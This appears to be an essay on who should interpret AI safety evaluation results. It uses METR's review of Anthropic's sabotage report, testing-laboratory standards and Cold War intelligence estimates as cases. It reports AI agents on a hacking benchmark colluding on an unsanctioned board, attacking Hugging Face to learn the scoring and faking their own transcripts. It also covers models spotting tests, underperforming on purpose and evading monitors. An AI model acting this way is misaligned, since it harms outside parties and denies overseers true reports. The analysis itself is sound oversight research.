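| Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
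| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Yes | Significant problems | Uncertain |

METR's main worry in the sabotage review was that the model might recognise artificial test situations and behave better in them. It also listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR rates the reasoning separately from the conclusion, so a reader who thinks it agreed with the conclusion too readily can still use its list of problems.

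The review also shows how much an interpreter relies on what the supplier discloses. METR asked Anthropic for clarification on more than two dozen points. Anthropic privately admitted methodological problems in an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. An interpreter who had received only the published figures would not have known about these problems.

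Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR's questions and draft, after which METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR reviewed both versions and recommends reading its review of the original, so that readers can see what Anthropic first claimed (METR, 2026). METR was only partly independent of Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.

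### Who benefits from neutral measurements

In 2026 a critic who had written one of the tasks in METR's test suite came to doubt that neutral measurement reduces the danger from AI. The critic pointed to METR's time-horizon chart, perhaps the best-known result in AI safety, and asked whose decisions it informs. Safety researchers use it to plan their work, but two partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, treated the trend as the one exponential curve to bet on, and a magazine article used it as evidence that AI investment was not a bubble. Investors and AI companies gain from knowing how fast models improve. The public bears much of the risk and, on this argument, learns little that it could not find out by using the models.

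The critic also feared that such a chart could speed up the progress it measures. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chipmakers planned around, and developers might treat the time-horizon trend the same way. The critic preferred tests that imply how developers should behave. For instance, a test of how easily people can monitor a model implies that developers should make their models easier to monitor.

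The critic conceded one reply, that governments also use such measurements and are probably closer to their citizens' interests than companies are. Another reply was that the chart cannot have caused the progress of many of the models on it, because METR published it in March 2025, after their release. On this view, models improve because of computing power and research, whatever anyone believes about the chart. The chart had also helped forecasters estimate when AI might become dangerous.

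The critic's only evidence is a few prominent citations, and nobody has shown that the chart led to any additional investment. More interpretation by evaluators might not have helped either, because METR explained the limits of its chart and investors could still read it however they wanted. Still, the argument weakens the idea that an evaluator stays neutral by publishing numbers without comment, because other people will interpret the numbers, and those with money at stake have the most reason to do it quickly and loudly.

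The proposed remedy goes much further than letting evaluators explain their results. Evaluators would choose what to measure based on how they wanted developers to behave, so a developer who disliked a result could fairly call the test biased.

### The rule for testing laboratories

Laboratories that test materials and products have a more modest solution. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, lets them add "opinions and interpretations" to their results. The main conditions, quoted in guidance from European Accreditation (2023), are that only people the laboratory has authorised to give opinions and interpretations may release them, and that the laboratory must document the basis for them. *7.8.7 Reporting Opinions and Interpretations*, a guide to the relevant clause, adds that interpretations must be based on the test results and clearly labelled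 as interpretations in the report.

UKAS, the British body that checks whether laboratories are competent, once excluded opinions and interpretations from accreditation but now considers them an inherent part of testing, according to Knowledge Hub's *UKAS Guidance on the Application of ISO/IEC 17025*. Calibration, where a laboratory compares an instrument with a reference, is treated differently. In its *Guidance on the Application of ISO/IEC 17025:2017*, UKAS expects that most calibration work will not need opinions, but it accredits them where the laboratory can show that they are necessary or appropriate. So the need for interpretation depends on the kind of measurement, and a test of whether a model could attack a company seems much further from calibration than from ordinary testing.

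Under the standard, a statement that a product meets or fails a set requirement does not count as an opinion. So an evaluator could report that the model in the intrusion test had missed a $10,000 threshold. But if it added that a small gang could afford the attack, an authorised person would have to release that sentence, label it and document the reasons. The standard also distinguishes interpretations from product certification, which has its own standard, so a laboratory can explain a result without certifying the product. Applied to AI, the standard would amount to a labelling rule for evaluators.

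The comparison is limited because a laboratory that explains why a steel bolt cracked can draw on a long record of other cracked bolts, while AI evaluators have no comparable record of how test scores relate to real break-ins. An authorised person could therefore follow every rule and still be guessing. The duty to document the basis for an interpretation would probably be the most useful, because it would show readers how much of the interpretation was guesswork. Under that duty, Anthropic would have had to publish its survey's answer options and its follow-up with the five employees alongside its conclusion.

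### The objection that experts have a stake

People who know enough to interpret an AI test have usually spent years on the subject, and they tend to care about the answer. Barnes described METR's basic mission as preventing dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise, which could incline METR to see danger. METR also depends on developers, which could incline it to be polite. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is very low, its conclusion goes against the first inclination and fits the second, but an outsider can't tell from the agreement alone whether either affected the result.

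The ISO standard deals with such interests without barring laboratories from interpreting their results. According to a checklist from IECEx, which certifies equipment for explosive atmospheres, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality, and it must keep looking for risks that arise from its own relationships or those of its staff. AI evaluators do less of this in public. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. Disclosing these things would take little effort and would alert readers to a possible bias, though not to its size.

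The other possible interpreters also have interests. A developer wants to sell its model, an investor wants its shares to rise, and a regulator may want to avoid blame. The evaluator's interests matter less if it knows much more than they do about what went wrong in the test, and if it has to give reasons that others can criticise. Redwood Research, for example, has argued that alignment tests are less reliable than developers claim, because models may notice that they are being tested or underperform on purpose. A Redwood researcher pointed out that METR's Frontier Risk Report also relies on such tests, though METR was more uncertain about them than the companies were. If METR had published only data, Redwood would have had no such reasoning to criticise. Redwood is close to METR, however, since its staff have worked alongside METR's at OpenAI.

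This answer is weakest where critics cannot see the evidence, because the person who knows the most is then also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can count the options in Anthropic's survey now that METR has described them. But hardly anyone outside METR and Anthropic can examine the monitoring systems that the researcher attacked in March 2026, or judge whether they would have caught a model that wrote down its plans.

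## The case for several independent readings of the same data

If only the evaluator and the developer can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust the interpretation, whichever of them wrote it. One remedy is to give the data to more people. The evaluator and the developer can still each say what they think the results mean, but at least one other body has the same records and is free to contradict them both.

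In the intrusion test, for example, the evaluator might conclude that a small gang could afford $5,000 for a break-in. A bank's security team, which knows less about the test but more about real networks, might notice from the same records that every successful run used a flaw in an old program that few companies still have.

Extra readers protect against mistakes in interpretation but not against faults in the data. Suppose the data would mislead anyone with probability *q*, perhaps because runs are missing or the scoring program has a fault, and each reader independently misjudges sound data with probability *e*. The probability that all *n* readers are wrong is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*e*ⁿ. If *q* is 10% and *e* is 20%, a single reader is wrong 28% of the time. Two readers are both wrong about 14% of the time and three about 11%, but no number of readers can bring the figure below 10%. In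 practice the gain is smaller, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Disagreement is also useful because it shows the public that the data do not settle the question. Studies that give one data set to many teams suggest that experts disagree more than most people expect.

### What the readers would need

Readers can't reinterpret a score on its own. They need the transcripts, which record step by step what the model did, and they need failed runs as well as successful ones to tell whether three break-ins came from ten attempts or three hundred. They need the scoring code because two versions of a scoring rule can count the same run differently. They also need notes on elicitation, including which prompts and tools the evaluator tried, how large the budget was, and what the evaluator didn't have time to try.

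Public reporting falls far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6%. Only one party had reported any results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

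When several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases, so someone with a single published score has little idea how much of it depends on the set-up. The organisations may have run the tests separately and under different settings, so these differences don't show how often people would disagree about the same records.

Sharing more data would create security risks, because every additional reader who holds sensitive material is another target. METR (2026) reported that hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models were probing its public systems in May 2026. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. That data should have come only from models that anyone can use, but it accidentally included some sensitive material. An outside researcher reported the bug, and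 METR believes that the attackers never found it. METR treats a model's hidden reasoning as sensitive, so the part of a transcript that best explains the model's behavior is also among the hardest to share.

Test secrecy is a separate obstacle. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their questions to substantially reduce the risk of later models training on them. The department suggests tailoring disclosure to the audience. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more sensitive material, and developers could see the weaknesses they have to fix. For a question set about weapons, the evaluator would publish how it built and checked the set, possibly with invented examples. Few bodies could therefore offer a competing interpretation of a bioweapons test.

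Another solution is embedded assessment, which brings the readers to the data. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors working in a developer's offices can use sensitive records under better physical security than remote access allows. They would require the developer to give a reason whenever it refused a request for information. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. These terms are important because the developer would still control the building. Charnock and colleagues also expect some assessments to need several evaluation organisations to cover all the technical areas.

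### Israel after the 1973 war

Intelligence services have tried competing interpretations for decades, often after a failure. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel before it had called up most of its reserves. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had rated war unlikely until almost the last moment. Its analysts believed Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. So they interpreted the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise.

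At least one officer disagreed, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, who worked in intelligence at the army's Southern Command. In the first days of October he wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on to Aman's headquarters.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report of April 1974, the commission blamed senior Aman officers for clinging to their theory and criticised Aman's monopoly on assessing the risk of war. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, collected information but had little capacity to analyse it, and the foreign ministry's research department was weak. The commission wanted both to have proper research units, so that ministers would hear more than one assessment. Both expanded their research, although Aman kept the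 leading role.

Aman also set up a review office, often known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "on the contrary". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, said in 2007 that the office criticises Aman's assessments, writes papers that argue the opposite, and examines unwelcome developments that the rest of the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Its papers go straight to the head of Aman and the main decision-makers, so an analyst's superior can't stop them as Siman-Tov's did. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's approval to publish is in a position closer to Siman-Tov's than to the review office's.

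The research units and the review office all existed on 7 October 2023, but Hamas's attack still took Israel by surprise. They may have prevented other mistakes in the previous fifty years, though nobody knows how many. But separate offices give little protection when most of the people in them share an assumption, and before the attack Israeli officials widely believed that Hamas did not want a major war.

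### Team B

The best-known experiment with competing interpretations in the United States began with a political complaint about the annual estimates of Soviet long-range nuclear forces by the CIA and other agencies. The agencies had overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap" and then underestimated them in the late 1960s. By the mid-1970s, critics thought the estimates were still too low. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that outsiders analyse the evidence independently. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

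Three outside panels received the classified data behind the official estimate. One studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian of Russia Richard Pipes, caused most of the controversy and is usually what people mean by Team B. It acknowledged that its members had been chosen because they took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Nitze, a prominent critic of the government's arms-control policy.

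Team B concluded that the agencies had concentrated on things they could count, such as missiles, and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It argued that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, not just to deter one.

The panel did badly where later counts allow a check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had built about 235. (In 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had promised to build no more than 30 a year, though that was roughly the existing rate.) The panel also suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, though it had found no evidence that they had one.

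The CIA's record was also poor. In 1989 its analysts reviewed its past forecasts and found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces. The official forecasts were therefore already too high when Team B argued that they understated the threat. A panel of critics who thought the CIA was exaggerating would have been more useful, but none was appointed.

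Pipes later defended the exercise by arguing that his panel was assessing Soviet aims, which he said the agencies had neglected, and not the number of aircraft. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee supported competitive analysis in principle but objected that the panel represented only one part of the range of opinion.

When interpreters are selected for their views, their conclusion is very weak evidence. Suppose a panel has a 90% chance of raising the alarm if a threat is real and an 80% chance if it is not. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of a real threat by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The panel's arguments can still be good, as a defence lawyer's can. Team B, for example, reasonably warned against assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But a court has lawyers for both sides and a judge who represents neither, whereas in 1976 the agencies had to defend their estimate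 and also decide how much to change it.

An AI developer that picks its own outside interpreter is tempted to choose someone who worries less. It could reduce the suspicion that it has done so by letting somebody else choose, by also inviting known critics, or by committing to its choice before anyone has seen the results.

### The accounts of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI is probably the closest that AI evaluation has come to this arrangement. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models that work on tasks on their own, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to capture a hidden flag, but some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack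 on Hugging Face.

On 29 July, Hugging Face published its own account of the rogue AI attack on it. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood wrote their report together, so their agreement does not count as two independent interpretations.

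OpenAI supplied the records that METR and Redwood analysed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than a hundred.

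The investigation nearly ended with most of the evidence missing. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and then about 200 more. METR asked for a broader set but offered to publish without one if its report described the gap, and OpenAI initially chose that option. METR then took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. It could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With these, METR could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

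METR discovered the gap because it had both the messages and the transcripts and could check one against the other. An interpreter who receives only a selection of transcripts cannot make this check. The additional data also changed METR's interpretation. METR had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. METR also learned that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. It found faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently from small experiments.

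The table compares METR and Redwood's conclusions with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Did impossible tasks contribute? | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Looking for solutions was a primary driver; ideas about the scoring kept many agents going | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
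| Did ethical concerns restrain them? | Some limits held while the group went further out of bounds | Very rarely |
| Did training contribute? | Probably, by reinforcing similar cheating | Outside the agreed questions |
| Would better monitoring have caught them? | Yes, more than a day before the break-in | Outside the agreed questions |

The two reports disagree less about motive than they appear to. Both explain that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags but believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did no such check. The public version misled the agents and would have misled a reader too, which is a good reason to share the scoring code that was actually in use. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions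 or other agents' transcripts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30, but METR had no time to check the classifications closely.

Hugging Face's account was the only one based on separate records, which came from its own systems. Fortune (2026), reporting on that account in July, described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data sets. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but presumably not their reasoning, so it would have had trouble learning about their interest in the scoring.

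The reports also interpret one exchange differently. An agent suggested emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get information). OpenAI presents this as a sign that some ethical limits survived. METR points out that these agents were already hacking, and it found that agents which recognised the attack as wrong usually joined in anyway. Both interpretations fit the exchange, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would probably think better of the agents.

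OpenAI alone examined the questions that matter most for its own responsibility: how its training had contributed, why its monitoring had not covered these tests, and why warning signs that a team noticed in late May did not lead to an earlier response. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR reported only that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended flaw.

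Even where both reports cover the same question, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations, because OpenAI drew on METR's findings when it wrote its own report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its decisions about editing and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied.

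One of the outside investigators kept broader opinions for a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which described the incident as a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and suggested that the law require this after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it. Such a body could have examined OpenAI's training and monitoring without first needing the company to agree to its questions.

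## Intelligence history: services that judged data in which they had a stake

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI judged some of the evidence about its own conduct. America's armed services were often in a similar position during the Cold War. They collected much of the information about enemy forces and helped interpret it, and their budgets or reputations depended on the conclusions. The government has since declassified many of their estimates, so researchers can compare the services' forecasts with the forces that existed.

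Intelligence work has two boundaries that people often confuse. The first is between collectors, who obtain information, and analysts, who judge what it means, and the second is between analysts and policymakers, who decide what to do about it. A full bar on data suppliers interpreting their results would enforce the first boundary, while a verdict bar is closer to the second. Sherman Kent, the American most often cited in favour of separation, wrote mainly about analysts and policymakers.

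### What Kent wanted to separate

Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. After the war the State Department took over the branch and split its analysts among its regional policy offices. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, as Davis recounts in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*. He argued that analysts who worked for policy officials would bend their conclusions to fit their bosses' wishes or fears. He thought good management could solve the other problems of working so closely together, but that only a separate organisation for analysts could solve this one.

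Kent thought analysts were in more danger of being too far from policymakers than too close, because analysts who don't know what a decision is about can't provide anything useful. If policymakers asked, analysts could also compare possible courses of action, as long as they did not say which one they preferred, a restriction that is roughly a verdict bar. Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, trace the idea to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in the 1920s wanted to separate the staff who investigate from the staff who act.

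Kent put no such barrier between gathering facts and interpreting them. *The Content of Intelligence*, a paper in the CIA's files that follows the plan of his book, divides strategic intelligence into basic description, current reporting and speculative evaluation, and treats all three as parts of one subject. It gives an example of what goes wrong when the people who gather facts don't know how the facts will be used. An American transport officer who had to unload fighter planes at Algiers had very detailed information about the port, but not about the width of the streets leading out of it. He had the planes' wings taken off, although at least one street was wide enough to leave them on.

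Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, reviewed Kent's book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). He thought Kent kept analysts too separate. In his view, Kent's analysts treated the future as already fixed and thought they only had to report it to the planners. Kendall called this "absolute" prediction, and his example was a forecast that General de Gaulle would come to power in exactly six months. He preferred a "contingent" prediction, which would name the factors that would decide whether de Gaulle came to power and explain how outsiders could influence them. This would require analysts to consider alternative American policies, so Kendall wanted them to work closely with elected leaders. He also wanted them to get fresh information from the field by telephone, which would have brought them closer to the collectors.

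*What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) presents Kent and Kendall as the two voices that defined a national debate. Davis, who had worked under Kent, found too little evidence to conclude that they had debated at all. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript, and apparently never thought Kendall's review worth answering. Most of the public argument at the time was about how to organise a central agency. In any case, neither man proposed that collectors should withhold their opinions, so Kent's authority gives little support to a rule that would stop data suppliers from giving theirs.

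Kent later complained about collectors. In notes for lectures in 1971, which Davis describes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, he wrote that intelligence people were so proud of their "nuggets" that they passed them around before anyone had evaluated them, and that policymakers then became amateur analysts. Davis takes him to mean the collectors. Even a collector fully barred from interpreting data could do this by forwarding one alarming message without comment, and the choice of message would influence the reader.

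### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. The intelligence agencies' 1954 forecast, that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, had been quite good. But at an air display in 1955, observers saw what looked like at least 20 Bisons, a new four-engine jet. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, explains that the Soviets had apparently flown the same 10 aircraft past in different formations. Analysts reasoned that 20 in the air could mean as many as 40 in all, since some of any bomber force is always under repair. In July the Soviets showed three Bears, propeller-driven heavy bombers that also seemed to be in regular production.

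In March 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959, up from about 40 and 35. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) acknowledges that the analysts did not have enough information to be confident about the planned size of the bomber force. They relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. They reasoned that missiles would not be ready in time, so the Soviets would need aircraft to attack the United States and would put great effort into building them.

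More than a year later the force had hardly grown. *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, a CIA memo of May 1957, estimated that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The previous summer's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The table shows how the forecast for 1959 changed. Its last two figures come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, who worked in the White House, compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates.

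| Year of the estimate | Forecast for 1959 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 | Jet heavy bombers |
| 1956 | 700 | Bisons and Bears in service |
| 1957 | 250–450 | Heavy bombers and tankers |
| 1958 | 100–150 | Heavy bombers and tankers |

The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, according to the CIA's history. If the 1958 estimate was about right, the 1956 forecast was roughly five times too high.

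The US Air Force gained most from the high forecast. It wanted more B-52 bombers, and in 1956 Congress voted it about $900 million more than the president had requested. But the Air Force's interest can't fully explain the mistake, because the State Department, the Army and the Navy had also agreed to the March estimate, even though the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The services divided only when the estimates began to fall. According to a footnote to John Eisenhower's memo, in 1957 the Army and the Joint Staff thought the new figures too high, while the Navy accepted only the lowest. The Air Force maintained that the figures covered only bombers, which would make any tankers additional. Its stake therefore probably did more to slow the correction than to cause the original error.

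Estimates of the Soviet bomber force went wrong mainly because data was scarce. The Soviet Union was so closed that analysts treated a parade as a major source, and the Soviet government decided what the parade contained. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them, which helped the White House refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. Because the flights were secret, the CIA did not explain why it lowered its figures that autumn. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get funding, or that the White House had cut the new ones to reduce spending.

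Definitions played a smaller part. The 1956 estimate projected that the Soviets would build about 1,160 heavy bombers by mid-1959 but have only 700 in operational units, so confusing production with operational strength could easily overstate the threat by two-thirds. The dispute over tankers had a similar effect, since a Bison used as a tanker doesn't drop bombs but may let another bomber reach its target.

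### The missile gap

As the bomber forecasts fell, concern shifted to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. John Eisenhower noted that the 1957 estimate projected that ten prototype ICBMs would be available in 1959. The 1958 estimate repeated that figure, but added that only half might work at any given time and that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961. The same analysts had just concluded that the Soviets had probably given up on a rapid build-up of heavy bombers, which gave the analysts some reason to expect a shift to missiles.

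By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast. For mid-1961 the CIA expected about 150 Soviet ICBM launchers, the Air Force about 200, and the Army and Navy about 50. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Besides test pads, the Soviets had only four combat launch pads for their first ICBM, at Plesetsk in the north.

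The order of the 1960 forecasts of Soviet missiles fits the services' interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, forecast the most, at 200, while the Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to it, forecast the fewest, at 50. The actual number was four, so even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was nearly as high as the Air Force's. The services' interests may explain why the forecasts differed, but they don't explain why all of them were far too high.

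The lack of data is a better explanation for that. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union were rare, and they ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The planes had photographed only part of the country, so an analyst who found no missile sites could not tell whether there were none or they were outside the photographed areas. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the high estimates by boasting about his missile production. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had, and the estimates fell within about a year.

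The forecast that the Soviets could have 500 missiles described what their industry was able to produce, but readers could easily take it as a prediction of what they would do. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the newest estimate described what the Soviets probably would build. The expected gap became smaller, and critics accused the administration of changing the method to get a better number. Gates had a stake too, since his president was trying to hold down military spending. But an estimate of what the Soviets would probably build was more useful for deciding how many missiles to buy. Evaluators run into the same problem when they report what an AI model could do with unlimited effort and readers assume that somebody will make that effort.

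Politicians also gained from the missile gap, which John F. Kennedy used against the Republicans in the 1960 election. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. The administration still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the correction did not undo the build-up that the original estimate had helped to justify.

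### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the US military command in Vietnam had the opposite interest. General William Westmoreland's staff had been reporting that they were wearing the enemy down, so they gained from a low count of enemy forces. They also controlled much of the evidence for the count, because the command and its South Vietnamese partners gathered the captured documents and questioned the prisoners. Of the three cases, this dispute is the closest to an AI evaluator interpreting its own data.

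Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had started to doubt the count the year before. A captured document listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province, where the command counted about 4,500. Adams found that many of the command's numbers for these part-time forces were old and had little evidence to support them. He concluded that the enemy's strength might be about twice the command's total of just under 300,000.

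When the agencies tried to write a joint estimate in the summer of 1967, they argued mostly about the village self-defence militia. An early draft put the militia at about 120,000. In August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, objected in a cable that including them would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. Reporters would notice the increase, he wrote, and draw a gloomy conclusion that no explanation could prevent. In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, reported from Saigon that Westmoreland's officers seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000. The CIA then gave way, and the November estimate used these categories:

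| Category | Number | In the military total? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 | Yes |
| Supply and administrative troops | 35,000–40,000 | Yes |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Yes |
| Political organisers | 75,000–85,000 | No, listed separately |
| Self-defence militia | About 120,000 in the early draft | No, described without a current number |

The three categories in the military total add up to between 223,000 and 248,000 people, and all five add up to between 418,000 and 453,000. The agencies could therefore nearly halve their count of the enemy by leaving out two categories, without changing their estimate for any category.

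The command had a respectable argument for leaving the militia out of its count of enemy forces. The militia included many women, old people and teenagers, most of them poorly armed, and they seldom left their villages. A general planning for a large battle would not want them counted with trained soldiers. But militia members laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans, and the guerrillas recruited from them. Critics also accused the command of including dead militia in its count of enemy losses. If it did, it was subtracting people it had never counted in the enemy force, which would make the enemy seem to be running out of men faster than it was.

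No later count has settled this dispute the way satellites settled the one about missiles. In late January 1968 the enemy attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive, and many Americans concluded that the official figures had misled them. The CIA again argued for a much higher total, and the command again rejected it. But regular troops and guerrillas did most of the fighting at Tet, so the offensive did not show whether the militia belonged in the total. Westmoreland later sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused his command of conspiring to hold down the numbers, but he withdrew the case in 1985 before the jury could decide.

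The evidence that a stake affected the result is stronger here than for the bombers or the missiles, because Abrams gave the expected press coverage as a reason. The data were also thin, since nobody had a reliable number for part-time fighters who lived at home and Adams had to extrapolate from a few provinces. That uncertainty made it easier to leave the militia out, because the command could say the figure was too weak to print. But the choice of definition changed the total. Even if the command had been fully barred from interpreting the data, it could still have published the figure of 223,000 to 248,000 with its list of categories and no comment. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is the scoring rule, and an evaluator who doesn't want an alarming result can choose one that leaves out partial successes.

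### Central estimating and shared photographs

The American government had tried to prevent one-sided readings before any of these disputes. Walter Bedell Smith, who became CIA director after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, was angry to learn that nobody had written an intelligence estimate before the attack. Davis (2002) explains in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* that no office existed to combine the agencies' views. Smith created a Board of National Estimates, with a small staff, and recruited Sherman Kent, who led it from 1952 until the end of 1967.

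The board asked each agency for a contribution, and the board's staff wrote a draft. Agency representatives argued over the text, and their chiefs then approved it or recorded a dissent in a footnote. The board itself had no bombers or missiles to pay for. The process was meant to keep any one service from being the only judge of evidence that affected its budget, and to let the president see where the services disagreed.

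The board did reveal disagreement. Readers of the three missile forecasts of 1960 could tell that the agencies knew very little, which a single compromise figure would have hidden. The board was less good at replacing poor data, because it got much of its data from the services. In May 1957 its members already doubted their forecast of about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960. They thought the agencies could probably agree on a quick correction to the estimate of current strength, but advised against publishing it separately from the other military forecasts. They proposed to wait for the services' revised figures in July and to ask for the services' contributions a month earlier than usual. The old forecast therefore stood for several more months.

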